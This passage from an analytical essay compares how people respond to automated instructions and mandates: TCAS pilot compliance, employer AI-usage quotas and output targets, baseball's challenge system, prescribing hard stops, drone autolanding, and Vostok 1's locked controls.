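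Engineers have also made TCAS better at coping with a crew that disobeys it. TCAS can reverse its instructions, but version 7.0 failed to do so when two aircraft climbed or descended together within 100 feet of each other vertically. Version 7.1 detects that one crew isn't complying and reverses the other crew's instruction. According to EUROCONTROL, it does this only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four seconds remain before the aircraft are closest.

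The system has an 11-second window in which to reverse if the first advisory comes 25 seconds before that point, but only one second if it comes 15 seconds before. A reversal can also fail if the disobedient crew then starts to follow its original advisory. So the improvement makes disobedience less dangerous, but still not a reasonable choice.

### What radar recordings show

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) measured how well pilots follow the rule, using 12 months of radar recordings from western and central Europe that covered more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft automatically report resolution advisories to the ground, so the researchers could compare each advisory with what the aircraft did next.

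They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and could score 1,032 of them. The other 144 told crews to avoid certain vertical speeds, but the radar messages didn't include those speeds.

The researchers scored the responses in two ways. The original, stricter method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed at a fixed time after the advisory. The more lenient method allows the crew five seconds to react and then requires the aircraft to change its vertical speed at a normal rate, so a crew can count as following the advisory before the aircraft reaches the required speed.

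| Response | Strict, 8 seconds | Strict, 12 seconds | Lenient, 8 seconds | Lenient, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | Not separated | Not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The largest disagreement is over opposite responses. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when its crew receives an instruction to level off. The pilot reacts after five seconds and slows the climb at 0.25g, the rate in ICAO's standard response. Eight seconds after the instruction, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute and needs another 1.3 seconds to level off. The strict method can count this as an opposite response, although the pilot is doing what ICAO expects.

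The strict method can also count a perfect response to an instruction to descend as a failure. An aircraft in level flight takes 3.1 seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute at 0.25g. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, the aircraft reaches that rate after 8.1 seconds, just too late for the eight-second check.

The strict figures received the publicity. The trade news site FlightGlobal reported from the study's first edition that crews had flown 33 per cent of advisories in the opposite direction, and IFATCA gave the figure as 34 per cent. But Michalski and Drozdowski found that most of the apparent opposite responses to level-off advisories came from crews who had been climbing or descending fast and levelled off late. They want data from aircraft recorders before deciding which method is better. The lenient method seems a fairer test of obedience because its standard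 is the response that ICAO expects of pilots.

Even on the lenient method, only 55 per cent of responses were fully correct after eight seconds. Crews followed 69 per cent of instructions to level off during a descent and 62 per cent of those to level off during a climb, but only 34 per cent of instructions to descend and 29 per cent of instructions to climb. About a quarter of the crews told to climb had not measurably responded after eight seconds.

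Level-off instructions made up about two-thirds of all the advisories. They typically occur when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards a height 1,000 feet from another aircraft's. The crew already plans to stop there, but TCAS calculates the risk from how fast the aircraft are closing, so the advisory may seem needless to the crew. IFATCA therefore advises pilots to slow their climb or descent to 1,500 feet a minute for the last 1,000 feet, which prevents many of these advisories.

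### Airlines, business jets and vertical separation

Airline crews followed the rule more often than others. Using the lenient method, Michalski and Drozdowski found that airline crews fully followed 59 per cent of advisories, compared with 51 per cent for cargo operators, 41 per cent for military and other flights, and 40 per cent for business aircraft. The samples were small for cargo operators (35 advisories) and for military and other flights (46), but larger for business aircraft (185).

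Airline crews followed 67 per cent of level-off instructions and business crews 47 per cent. For instructions to climb or descend, the figures were 34 and 25 percent. Business crews may have received more of the difficult instructions, but that doesn't fully explain their lower overall score, because they did worse on both types. The study doesn't show whether training, supervision or something else accounts for the gap.

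On a few flights, the rule had no effect because TCAS couldn't give resolution advisories. In 14 days of recordings covering about 122,000 airline flights, the system was off, broken or missing on 1.4 per cent. On another 0.6 per cent, it was in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. The researchers believe most of those crews had selected that mode by mistake.

The researchers looked at encounters where aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally, to see whether following instructions kept them further apart. When their figures for climb and descend advisories are combined, the average vertical gap was about 460 feet in the seven cases where crews followed the instruction, about 280 feet in the 26 where they didn't respond, and about 100 feet in the two where they did the opposite.

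This fits the way TCAS is supposed to work, but the numbers are very small. The selection also hides some of the benefit, because it would exclude a crew that obeyed and passed 1,200 feet from the other aircraft. When the instruction was to level off from a climb, crews who responded weakly passed further away than crews who followed the advisory. Many of those aircraft were never going to come very close, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the crew's response.

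The radar system updated every four seconds, so the researchers also couldn't tell exactly when an advisory began. A larger problem for judging the rule is that all the recordings were made long after it was introduced, so they show how well crews comply with it but not how much it changed their behaviour.

### Why pilots don't follow advisories

In its 2017 survey, EUROCONTROL had already asked pilots about their reasons, which the radar study didn't examine. About 3,800 pilots answered, and 1,387 of them had received a resolution advisory in the previous five years. From their replies, EUROCONTROL estimated that crews failed to follow about 11 per cent of advisories.

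That is far below the 45 per cent of responses that fell short in the radar study. The pilots were volunteers describing their own breaches of a safety rule, which probably lowered the figure. A pilot who climbed too slowly may also believe he followed the instruction. An organisation that relies on operators' own reports could therefore miss most of the weak responses.

In the survey, 131 pilots gave a main reason for not following an advisory.

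| Reason | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Saw the other aircraft or avoided it by eye | 59 |
| Advisory ended before they could respond | 20 |
| Too close to the ground | 14 |
| Did not trust the system | 6 |
| Parallel approaches or closely spaced runways | 6 |
| Conflicting instruction from a controller | 5 |
| Other reasons | 21 |

Only five pilots gave the reason that had mattered in Japan and at Überlingen, a conflicting instruction from a controller. The rule may have largely stopped pilots from following controllers over TCAS, but the survey can't establish this because it didn't ask how often controllers gave conflicting instructions. The rule did much less to stop pilots from trusting what they saw over TCAS.

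Seeing the other aircraft does not necessarily justify a pilot's override, even though it seems to give him information the system lacks. He may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and even the right one's height and path are hard to judge. EUROCONTROL describes a regional jet whose pilot received an instruction to climb away from an ultralight. He thought the ultralight was already above him, so he descended. It was 200 feet below, and the two aircraft passed 0.07 nautical miles (about 130 metres) apart horizontally, with 200 feet between their heights.

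EUROCONTROL judged that about 38 per cent of the refusals might have been legitimate, for example because the aircraft was near the ground or the advisory ended too soon. That estimate includes the six pilots who didn't trust the system. Including them seems generous, since distrust alone doesn't show that an advisory was wrong, and without them the share is about a third. An airline that punished every departure from an advisory would therefore punish many pilots who had little choice.

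Some crews lacked practice. One Boeing 777 crew ignored a TCAS instruction to descend past an aircraft climbing towards them, because they thought descending would bring the two closer together. TCAS sometimes issues these crossing advisories because it predicts that they will leave a larger gap between the aircraft. Surveyed pilots reported training for them much less often than for ordinary advisories.

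Surprise in training may also help. Among pilots who described an advisory they had followed, 54 per cent said their simulator sessions included unannounced TCAS events, compared with 42 per cent of those who described one they hadn't followed. This doesn't prove that surprise made them better at responding, because airlines that train this way may differ in other ways, but the idea would be cheap to test.

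### From a rule to an automatic response

Under a precedence rule, a pilot still has to carry out the instruction within seconds. Airbus has removed that step when the autopilot is on. According to EUROCONTROL, its system immediately flies the resolution advisory automatically. For a climb or descent, the target rate is 200 feet a minute more than TCAS requires, which makes the response easier for the crew to monitor. Once the danger has passed, the system returns the aircraft to the selected height. If the autopilot is off, the display shows the pilot how to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

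Ordinary TCAS is at level 4 on the ten-level scale, because it recommends one action and leaves the pilot to carry it out. With the automatic response, the aircraft acts first and the crew can intervene, which is closer to level 7. Unlike Auto-GCAS, the automatic response doesn't wait until after an alert pilot would have acted. IFATCA tells crews to leave the autopilot on and watch the manoeuvre closely.

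Automatic response mainly changes what happens when a pilot does nothing. Of 139 surveyed pilots who described what they did instead of following an advisory, 64 made no manoeuvre. If the autopilot had been on and able to respond, the aircraft would have followed those advisories unless the pilot stopped it. In about 59 per cent of the cases where pilots didn't follow an advisory, the aircraft had been under automatic control until then. An automatic response could have changed the outcome in many of these cases, but a pilot convinced he could see the other aircraft might still have disconnected the autopilot.

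EUROCONTROL rated the automatic response as far more effective against missed advisories than better training or stricter enforcement of the rule. The rating came from experts working through imagined scenarios, not from a comparison of flights. In 2017 the function was available on every Airbus type except the A340, but EUROCONTROL thought patents made it unlikely that other manufacturers would offer it.

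The radar study shows no clear advantage for Airbus. Under the lenient method, crews of the A320 family followed 61 per cent of advisories and crews of the Boeing 737-800 and -900 followed 54 per cent. Crews of Embraer regional jets had the highest rate, at 72 per cent. But the study didn't separate aircraft that had the automatic response from those that didn't, so these figures can't show whether it works.

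*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a SKYbrary summary last revised in March 2025, gives only the original study's results. To find out whether the automatic response has improved compliance, EUROCONTROL could repeat the study and identify, for each advisory, how the aircraft was equipped and whether the autopilot was on. Pilots may be more likely to fly by hand when they can see other traffic, so EUROCONTROL would also have to compare flights in similar conditions.

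## Quotas, monitoring and penalties

An airline can check from radar recordings whether a crew followed a TCAS instruction to climb. Office work done with an AI tool usually has no single correct response to check against, so many employers instead count how often staff use the tool. A usage mandate is an employer's order to use a tool, often with a measured minimum. Under a mandate, employers penalise staff for not opening the tool but leave them free to ignore its output.

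Usage is different from adherence. If head office required the shop manager to open the ordering program every evening, she could open it, close it and order 90 litres of milk as before. Her usage would be perfect even if she never followed a recommendation.

### Two hundred queries a month

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that imposed such a quota. The company built an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files, and opened it to about 5,000 non-production employees on 1 March 2025. By the end of the month, only 14.8 per cent of them had tried it.

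Gong and colleagues give the example of a salesperson who could use the assistant to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. The example is not a trial result, so it doesn't show that employees did their jobs better with the assistant.

On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all these employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short once would get a formal warning, and anyone who kept falling short would pay a fine of RMB 200, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

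The share of employees who had ever used the assistant rose to 46 per cent by the end of April and 59 per cent by the end of June. About two in five had still never used it three months into the compulsory scheme. In the average branch, only about a third of employees finished any month within 20 queries of the target. Many employees evidently risked the fine or didn't expect the company to collect it.

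Most employees who complied did just enough to meet the quota. Of the months in which an employee used the assistant at all, 12 per cent ended on exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent on 220 or fewer. Employees also made many of their queries late in the month. Each working day early in the month accounted for about 3 per cent of the month's queries, while each of the last few days accounted for 7 or 8 per cent.

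Gong and colleagues had the text of every query, and found that 31 per cent either repeated a query the same employee had already submitted that month or had nothing to do with work. A language model classified queries as work-related or not, and its labels largely matched those of human readers on a sample of 1,000. The 31 per cent could exclude some faking, because only exact copies counted as repeats. It could also include some honest use, since people sometimes repeat a question in the hope of a better answer.

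The size of the fine helps to explain both the refusals and the faking. At two per cent of monthly pay, it equals about three hours' pay in a 160-hour month. Suppose an employee gets nothing useful from the assistant, and a real work question takes two minutes to write and read. Two hundred questions would take nearly seven hours, so the employee would lose less by paying the fine. But if pasting in an old question takes ten seconds, 200 would take only about half an hour, so faking would be better than either. A larger fine would persuade more people to fake their queries without making the assistant any more useful to them.

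### Halving the quota

In July 2025 headquarters cut the target to 100, because branches reported that employees found 200 time-consuming and hard to reach. Headquarters didn't look at the queries first. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches waited for confirmation before acting. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight switched later in the year and 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December.

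This confusion allowed the researchers to make a comparison that would have been impossible in an orderly rollout. The invented figures below illustrate the comparison with average monthly queries per employee.

| | Before July | After July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch that halves the quota | 110 | 75 | −35 |
| Branch that keeps the old quota | 100 | 94 | −6 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −29 |

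Queries fell by 35 in the first branch, which had the new quota, and by six in a branch where the quota hadn't changed, perhaps because people were on holiday. Subtracting the six leaves 29 as the estimate of the new quota's effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Gong and colleagues applied it to all the branches and months together, and compared each employee's use with their own earlier use.

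The researchers found that halving the quota reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30 per cent of the average. About 26 of the 29 were repeated or off-task. Work-related queries fell by about three, but this could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 to a rise of about six. The number of queries with the highest score for relevance to the employee's work rose by 11.5. Monthly sales rose by 7 per cent among more than 500 sales staff, the only employees whose individual results the researchers could see.

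The method assumes that, without the new quota, use and sales would have changed in the same way in the branches that switched as in the others. Several checks support this. Use and sales had followed similar paths in both groups before the switch. Employees kept bunching at 200 until their own branch switched, so news of the change doesn't seem to have affected behaviour elsewhere. When the researchers shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times, the real effects were far outside the usual range of those calculated from the shuffled dates.

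Some doubt remains because the branches that eventually switched may already have been different. They had averaged 88 queries per employee beforehand, compared with 67 in those that never switched, though with so few branches that gap could be chance. The method also can't rule out another change in a branch at the same time, such as a new manager who both passed on the memo promptly and improved the sales routine.

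The sales result is less certain, because it comes from only eight branches and the plausible range is about 1 to 13 per cent. It also seems large for the time saved. Even if each of the 29 dropped queries took five minutes, an employee would gain less than two and a half hours a month, or about 1.5 per cent of working time. Gong and colleagues suggest that the old quota may also have drawn employees away from selling at the end of the month, and that employees may have used the assistant better once they had less to fake. Their data can't separate these explanations.

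The study can't show the effect of the original mandate, because every branch received it on the same day. The order probably caused much of the sudden rise in first use, but the assistant was only a month old, and some people would have tried it anyway. The effect on sales is even harder to judge, because the 7 per cent compares a quota of 100 with a quota of 200. If a branch sold 100 units a month before the mandate and 90 under the quota of 200, halving the quota would bring sales back to about 96, which is still worse than if the company had never set one. Sales could equally have risen under both quotas.

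The study also does not show that 100 is the right quota. Employees who had been finishing near 200 cut back on work-related queries as well as other queries, so the higher quota had kept up some use that at least looked like work.

### Mandates at larger companies

Several large employers have used milder penalties. In mid-2025 Julia Liuson, who runs a Microsoft division that makes AI coding tools, told managers to consider AI use when judging performance and wrote that using AI was "no longer optional", according to ITPro's *If you thought RTO battles were bad, wait until AI mandates start*. Accenture, a consulting firm, told senior staff that it would consider regular AI use in promotion decisions.

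By early 2026 Google had begun to count AI use in some software engineers' reviews, and Meta was planning to, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried as *Tech firms aren't just encouraging workers to use AI. They're enforcing It*. Managers in Amazon's cloud division considered AI use when deciding on promotions, although it wasn't part of reviews. At Starbucks, a quarter of technology employees' bonuses depend on department-wide goals that include AI adoption, according to Bloomberg's *Companies Push Employees to Use AI*.

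Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who hadn't adopted AI coding tools, according to a Fortune article of August 2025 cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Other employers have mostly issued warnings. The chief executive of Autodesk, a software maker, told the Journal that people who hold out against AI "probably won't survive long term". But he also said the biggest hurdle at his company had been access. The company had blocked some coding tools at first, and employees were using them in secret.

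The accounting and consulting firm KPMG set a more exact target for about 10,000 people in its US advisory business. According to People Matters' *KPMG sets 75% AI usage target for employees via internal dashboard*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, they should use AI on about three-quarters of working days. Employees said that a single prompt on any subject could count as a day's use, and that someone could automate prompts to run outside working hours. The dashboard also missed some newer coding tools, so an employee who worked only in those tools could score lower than a colleague who sent a chatbot one trivial prompt a day.

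There is little public evidence that these tools improved the work of the people told to use them. KPMG says that regular users tend to produce better work, but people who are already good at their jobs may also be quicker to take up new tools. A survey by the consulting firm Bain, cited by Bloomberg, found that most large companies were struggling to justify their AI spending with real gains in efficiency. Some companies also have a motive unrelated to their employees' performance. Brian Elliott, a workplace adviser, told the Journal that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google will find AI tools harder to sell if they can't make them work in their own offices. A mandate at one of these companies is therefore weak evidence that its managers have found the tools better.

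By mid-2026 some employers had stopped encouraging staff to use AI for its own sake. Amazon closed a leaderboard that ranked employees by their use of tokens, the units of text that AI models process and companies pay for. Some staff had been giving the AI pointless tasks to climb the rankings, and a senior vice president asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Cost was another reason. Uber, which had already spent its annual budget for one coding tool, limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool, and Walmart capped use of an in-house AI agent. *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, 31 July 2026) linked the wider change in incentives to these rising costs.

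Spending caps don't solve the problem with quotas, because they also measure token use rather than the usefulness of the work. Rewarding token use leads to too many pointless queries, while capping it may stop someone in the middle of useful work. Salesforce, which makes business software, says it now tracks how token use creates value for the business. That is a better measure, but much harder to determine from a usage log.

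### A target for output

A company can set a target for the work itself instead of counting employees' AI queries. One study examined a business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year. Productivity was measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version.

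The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target after ten months. Conditions were unusually good, including unlimited spending on AI tools and many new code repositories. In repositories from before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12 per cent and could have been due to chance.

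Announcing the mandate had little visible effect. Output rose by about 10 per cent at the mandate date, but nobody can separate that rise from the effects of anything else that affected the whole company at the time. The larger gains came after each developer started using AI. The researchers compared developers' output before and after that point with the output of colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. In their preferred estimate, output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, then grew with use to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The mandate may have contributed indirectly to these gains, because many developers took up AI in the months after it.

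The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. He and colleagues estimated a single average effect of starting at between 14 and 42 per cent, depending on the statistical method, and the results at the lower end could have been due to chance. Productive developers also use AI more because they have more work to put through it, which makes heavy use look more effective than it is.

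Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose along with the total. Developers worked only about one more day a month. However, AI tools can produce long code quickly, so extra lines are weak evidence of extra value. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the added code achieves.

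The target also left out the work of reviewing this code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The company turned to automated review, and the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The table combines these percentages with the growth in pull requests to give rough numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start.

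| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| At least one human review | 89 | 211 |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many as before were merged with no human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure wouldn't detect code that works today and will be hard to maintain. The company's monthly spending per developer on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, while output per developer rose about 1.7 times.

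He and colleagues cite experiments, the earliest from 2023, in which developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI, but these results don't show that a whole company can double its output. The trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI came out only in July 2025, the month after the company set its target. The study itself compares developers with and without AI, and doesn't test whether AI would have done better alone.

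An output target is harder to meet with worthless activity than a quota of queries, because a pull request at least has to change the code. But a developer who submits more code gives colleagues more to review, while the medical-device company's faked queries mostly wasted the time of the people who wrote them. An employer that sets an output target needs to count reviewers' time and attention too.

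### Grading the umpires

Major League Baseball spent more than two decades grading its umpires against a machine before it let the machine change a call. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area above the plate that varies with the batter's height. If it did, the pitch is a strike. Otherwise it is usually a ball.

In 2001 Major League Baseball began installing QuesTec, a camera system, at some ballparks to check umpires' ball and strike calls. The league judged umpires by how often they agreed with the system and treated anything below 90 per cent as substandard, according to the Lawrence Journal-World (2003). In March 2003, 47 of the 68 umpires said they had no confidence in the system, and their union filed a grievance claiming it was inaccurate. Pitchers and managers complained that the same umpires called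 a different strike zone in parks with cameras, and one pitcher, Curt Schilling, smashed a camera after a defeat.

If the pitchers and managers were right, umpires were changing their calls to match the camera system, but only in parks that had it. That would explain why the cameras made the strike zone less consistent from park to park, at least while only some parks had them.

The dispute ended in December 2004 with a new labour contract. The Southeast Missourian reported that the league kept the system but agreed that supervisors would use videotape and inspection during games to evaluate any umpire the system rated below standard. This review gave umpires some protection if the cameras were wrong.

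Since 2009, umpires have received an electronic evaluation of every game they work behind the plate. They missed an average of 16.58 calls a game in 2016 and 10.88 in 2025, about a third fewer, according to league figures in AP's *Ex-ump Richie Garcia worries current umps will be embarrassed when robots overturn* (2026). The feedback may have helped, but the league was already grading every umpire in 2016, so its effect can't be established from these figures. The league also changed its tracking equipment in 2017, and several veteran umpires retired during those years.

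The figures also don't show how accurate the tracker is, because they count a call as missed whenever the umpire disagrees with the tracker. The tracker would score 100 per cent by definition. A fair comparison would need a separate, more precise measurement of the same pitches. The correct call also depends partly on how the league chooses to define the strike zone. The rulebook describes a three-dimensional space, with limits set by the batter's shoulders, uniform and knees. For the automated system, the league uses a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, with its top at 53.5 per cent of the batter's height and its bottom at 27 per cent. An umpire who applied the rulebook perfectly would therefore still disagree with the automated system on some pitches.

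### Two challenges a game

In 2026 the league began to let batters, pitchers and catchers challenge the umpire's call on a pitch. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the tracker's reading is final when a call is challenged. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

The umpires accepted this change more formally than they had accepted QuesTec, though they had little power to stop it. Field Level Media's *Ball-strike challenge system likely in 2026 pending Tuesday vote* (2025) reported that their union's agreement with the league already included provisions for the automated system. A committee of six owners, four players and one umpire made the final decision (MLB, 2025), so the owners could have approved the system alone.

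Players made 10,557 challenges in the first season and won 54 per cent of them, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Players choose which calls to challenge, so this figure is not the umpires' overall error rate. Players made 4.35 challenges a game, compared with about 152 calls a game in 2025, so about 97 per cent of calls went unchallenged.

The limit on lost challenges makes players choose carefully. They won 61 per cent of their challenges in the first three innings, when a team still needs to save some for later, but only 40 per cent in the ninth and usually final inning, when there is little reason to save them. The medical-device company's quota penalised employees for using the system too little, whereas baseball penalises players for using it when they are wrong, so players have no reason to make challenges just to raise a count.

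Umpires have mixed feelings about being corrected. Richie Garcia, a former umpire, said it was humiliating to be corrected in front of 30,000 or 40,000 people. Ted Barrett, who retired in 2022, said that being overturned by earlier video reviews felt like failing at his job, but that he was also relieved not to have cost a team the game. QuesTec could damage an umpire's record without correcting his mistake, whereas a successful challenge corrects the mistake before it affects the result.

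The published results can still be unfair to individual umpires. Among those with more than 100 challenges, the share of challenged calls that the tracker overturned ranged from 42 to 66 per cent. An umpire near the top of that range may be less accurate, or players may have challenged only his clearest mistakes. The league would have to check all his calls, including those nobody challenged, to find out which.

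Challenges corrected about 2.3 calls a game, only about a fifth of umpires' mistakes if they missed as many calls in 2026 as in 2025. The league could have corrected the rest by letting the tracker call every pitch, which it tested in the minor leagues. According to Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026), the league said that fans, players and managers clearly preferred challenges.

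## Taking away the operator's power to intervene

Baseball left the first call on every pitch to the umpire. Other organisations have stopped operators from acting by using software that blocked their commands, machines that did the task for them or locks on the controls. Boeing installed a system that could change an airliner's flight path and did not tell the pilots it existed.

### A prescription the computer refuses

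A hard stop is a software feature that blocks an action until the user meets a set condition. In a hospital, it can block a doctor's order, although the computer can't prescribe anything itself.

The milder alternative is an on-screen warning, which doctors often ignore. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010), Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested an alert that doctors had to answer. They attributed the modest results of earlier prescribing software to doctors' low response to its warnings. In a separate trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, the same group tried a near-total block.

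The block covered the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can strengthen warfarin's effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes how the researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians, nearly all junior doctors, into two groups. If someone in the first group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once, the computer displayed a message that it could not process the order. The clinician could get round the block by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. The second group worked as usual, which at one of the hospitals meant that a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered the combination.

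The researchers counted it as a success if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes.

| | Block | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Did not reorder within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Reordered | 83 | 128 |

The block raised the success rate fourfold, but the researchers ended the trial early, in February 2007, because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported that two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, in some cases for as long as three days. Penn Medicine, the hospitals' parent organisation, said that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quoted Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". The two statements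 may differ because a patient who waits three days for warfarin runs a higher risk of a clot even if none forms.

The hospitals' ethics board had thought the block so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the second group might be unethical. It allowed the trial only if someone monitored the patients, and that monitoring revealed the delays.

The ten-minute measure could not have revealed them, because it counted it as a success when a doctor gave up on an urgently needed drug. It also left out pharmacists' calls to doctors, which may have stopped some of the 128 repeat orders in the second group from reaching patients.

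Even so, the block may have been worth keeping in some form. If the first group had behaved like the second, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have succeeded instead of 111. The block therefore stopped about 85 extra orders, or 21 for each patient whose treatment it delayed. Assuming a serious bleed and a delay do equal harm, the block did more good than harm if more than four of those orders, or just under 5 per cent, would have led to a serious bleed. The trial measured orders, not bleeds, so it can't show whether that many would have.

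Alerts that leave the decision with the doctor have a better record. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of alerts and prompts, and almost all reported better prescribing. In one exception, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart operations.

### Landing without a pilot

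Automatic landing goes further than a hard stop, because the machine does the task itself. In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of acquisition, criticised the US Air Force for using trained pilots to land its Predator drones by hand. The Army used automatic landing and operators with less training, and Young argued that it lost fewer aircraft. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009) notes that news outlets reported his figures differently and his staff issued corrections, so the exact comparison is uncertain.

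The US Air Force had bought 195 Predator drones since 1994 and lost 65 of them in Class A mishaps, the US military's most serious category of accident, according to Pentagon figures in Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009). The Pentagon attributed 36 per cent of these losses to human error, and 15 per cent of the accidents happened during landing.

Those percentages don't support Young's explanation. Air and Space Forces Magazine reported that he blamed the Air Force's much higher loss rate on its lack of automatic landing. Fifteen per cent of 65 is about ten aircraft, so even a landing system that never failed would have left about 55 losses. Most of the human errors must also have happened at other stages of flight.

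The Air Force had practical objections too. No automatic landing system was available for the Predator, and the one on its larger Global Hawk drone was too heavy, according to Air and Space Forces Magazine. One cause of landing accidents was the signal delay when a pilot in the United States landed a drone overseas. If the picture took one second to reach the pilot and the command took another to return, a drone approaching at 40 metres a second would travel 80 metres in that time, not counting the pilot's reaction time. Instead of automating landings, the Air Force moved crews close to the runways to handle them, which reduced accidents.

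An Air Force officer also said that the service would eventually add automatic landing to its large drones (Malenic, *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses*). But the Predator's accident rate fell without it, from 13.7 Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours in its first dozen years to 4.79 in the years from 2009, according to *When Drones Fall From The Sky* (2014). If landing accidents made up 15 per cent of the total throughout the earlier period, eliminating all of them would have reduced the rate only to about 11.6. Experience, forward crews and other changes evidently reduced it far more.

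Meanwhile the Army's record got worse. Its Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator designed to land automatically, had 15 accidents in 2016, or one every 5,108 hours, according to C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018). That is about 20 per 100,000 hours, although the count may include less serious accidents that the Air Force's Class A figures leave out. Of 35 Class A accidents, at least 11 seem to have involved engine trouble and seven a lost control link, and three drones flew into mountains. Automatic landing would not have prevented any of these accidents.

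The Army did not eliminate human error either. For its smaller Shadow drone, the share of accidents it attributed to people rose from 17 per cent in 2016–2018 to 40 per cent in 2019–2021, according to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*. The share could have risen because operators made more mistakes or because the machines broke down less often.

Automatic landing may still be the better choice, since landing is a well-defined task that a drone repeats on every flight, and a distant pilot is at a disadvantage. But Young compared whole fleets that flew different aircraft on different missions. To find out which method was better, the Pentagon needed to compare how often manual and automatic landings ended in accidents on the same type of drone.

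### The code in the envelope

Soviet engineers locked the manual controls of Vostok 1, the first spacecraft to carry a person, before Yuri Gagarin's flight on 12 April 1961. Automatic systems or ground control would run the whole mission. Spacefacts' *Human Orbital Spaceflights* explains that the controls were locked because doctors and engineers didn't know how a person would react to weightlessness. An envelope on board contained a code for unlocking them in an emergency.

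Vostok 1's planners had no evidence that the automatic controls would do better than a pilot in orbit, because nobody had been there. They weighed the risk that a disoriented pilot would ruin a flight that was going well against the risk of keeping a clear-headed pilot from intervening, which would do no harm as long as the automatic systems worked. According to ESA's *The flight of Vostok 1*, the spacecraft also had two redundant automatic systems to point it in the right direction before its rocket fired to bring it home.

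The code dealt well with the fear that Gagarin would become disoriented. If he could open an envelope, read three digits and enter them, he could probably think clearly enough to fly. But the arrangement would work only if he could reach the envelope and had time to open it.

At least two people were unwilling to rely on that and decided on their own to tell Gagarin the code. Ivanovsky, who escorted him to the capsule, whispered it to him, 1-2-5, but Gagarin smiled and said that his instructor had already given it to him (The Moscow Times, 2011). The controls were still locked, but Gagarin could now unlock them from memory.

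Gagarin never needed the code. He reported that he had felt normal throughout and that a pilot could have oriented the spacecraft by hand using its optical sight. One flight couldn't show that every pilot would cope, but it greatly weakened the original reason for the lock. An organisation that locks controls because it doesn't know how operators will react should reconsider the lock once it has evidence of how they do react.

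### Locked dials on the factory floor

Machinists traditionally set a machine tool's speed (how fast it turned) and feed (how fast the cutter moved through the metal). After the Second World War, American manufacturers began to run these machines from punched tape, a method called numerical control. A programmer in an office set the speed and feed. The operator loaded the metal and watched, but could still use override dials to run the machine faster or slower than programmed.

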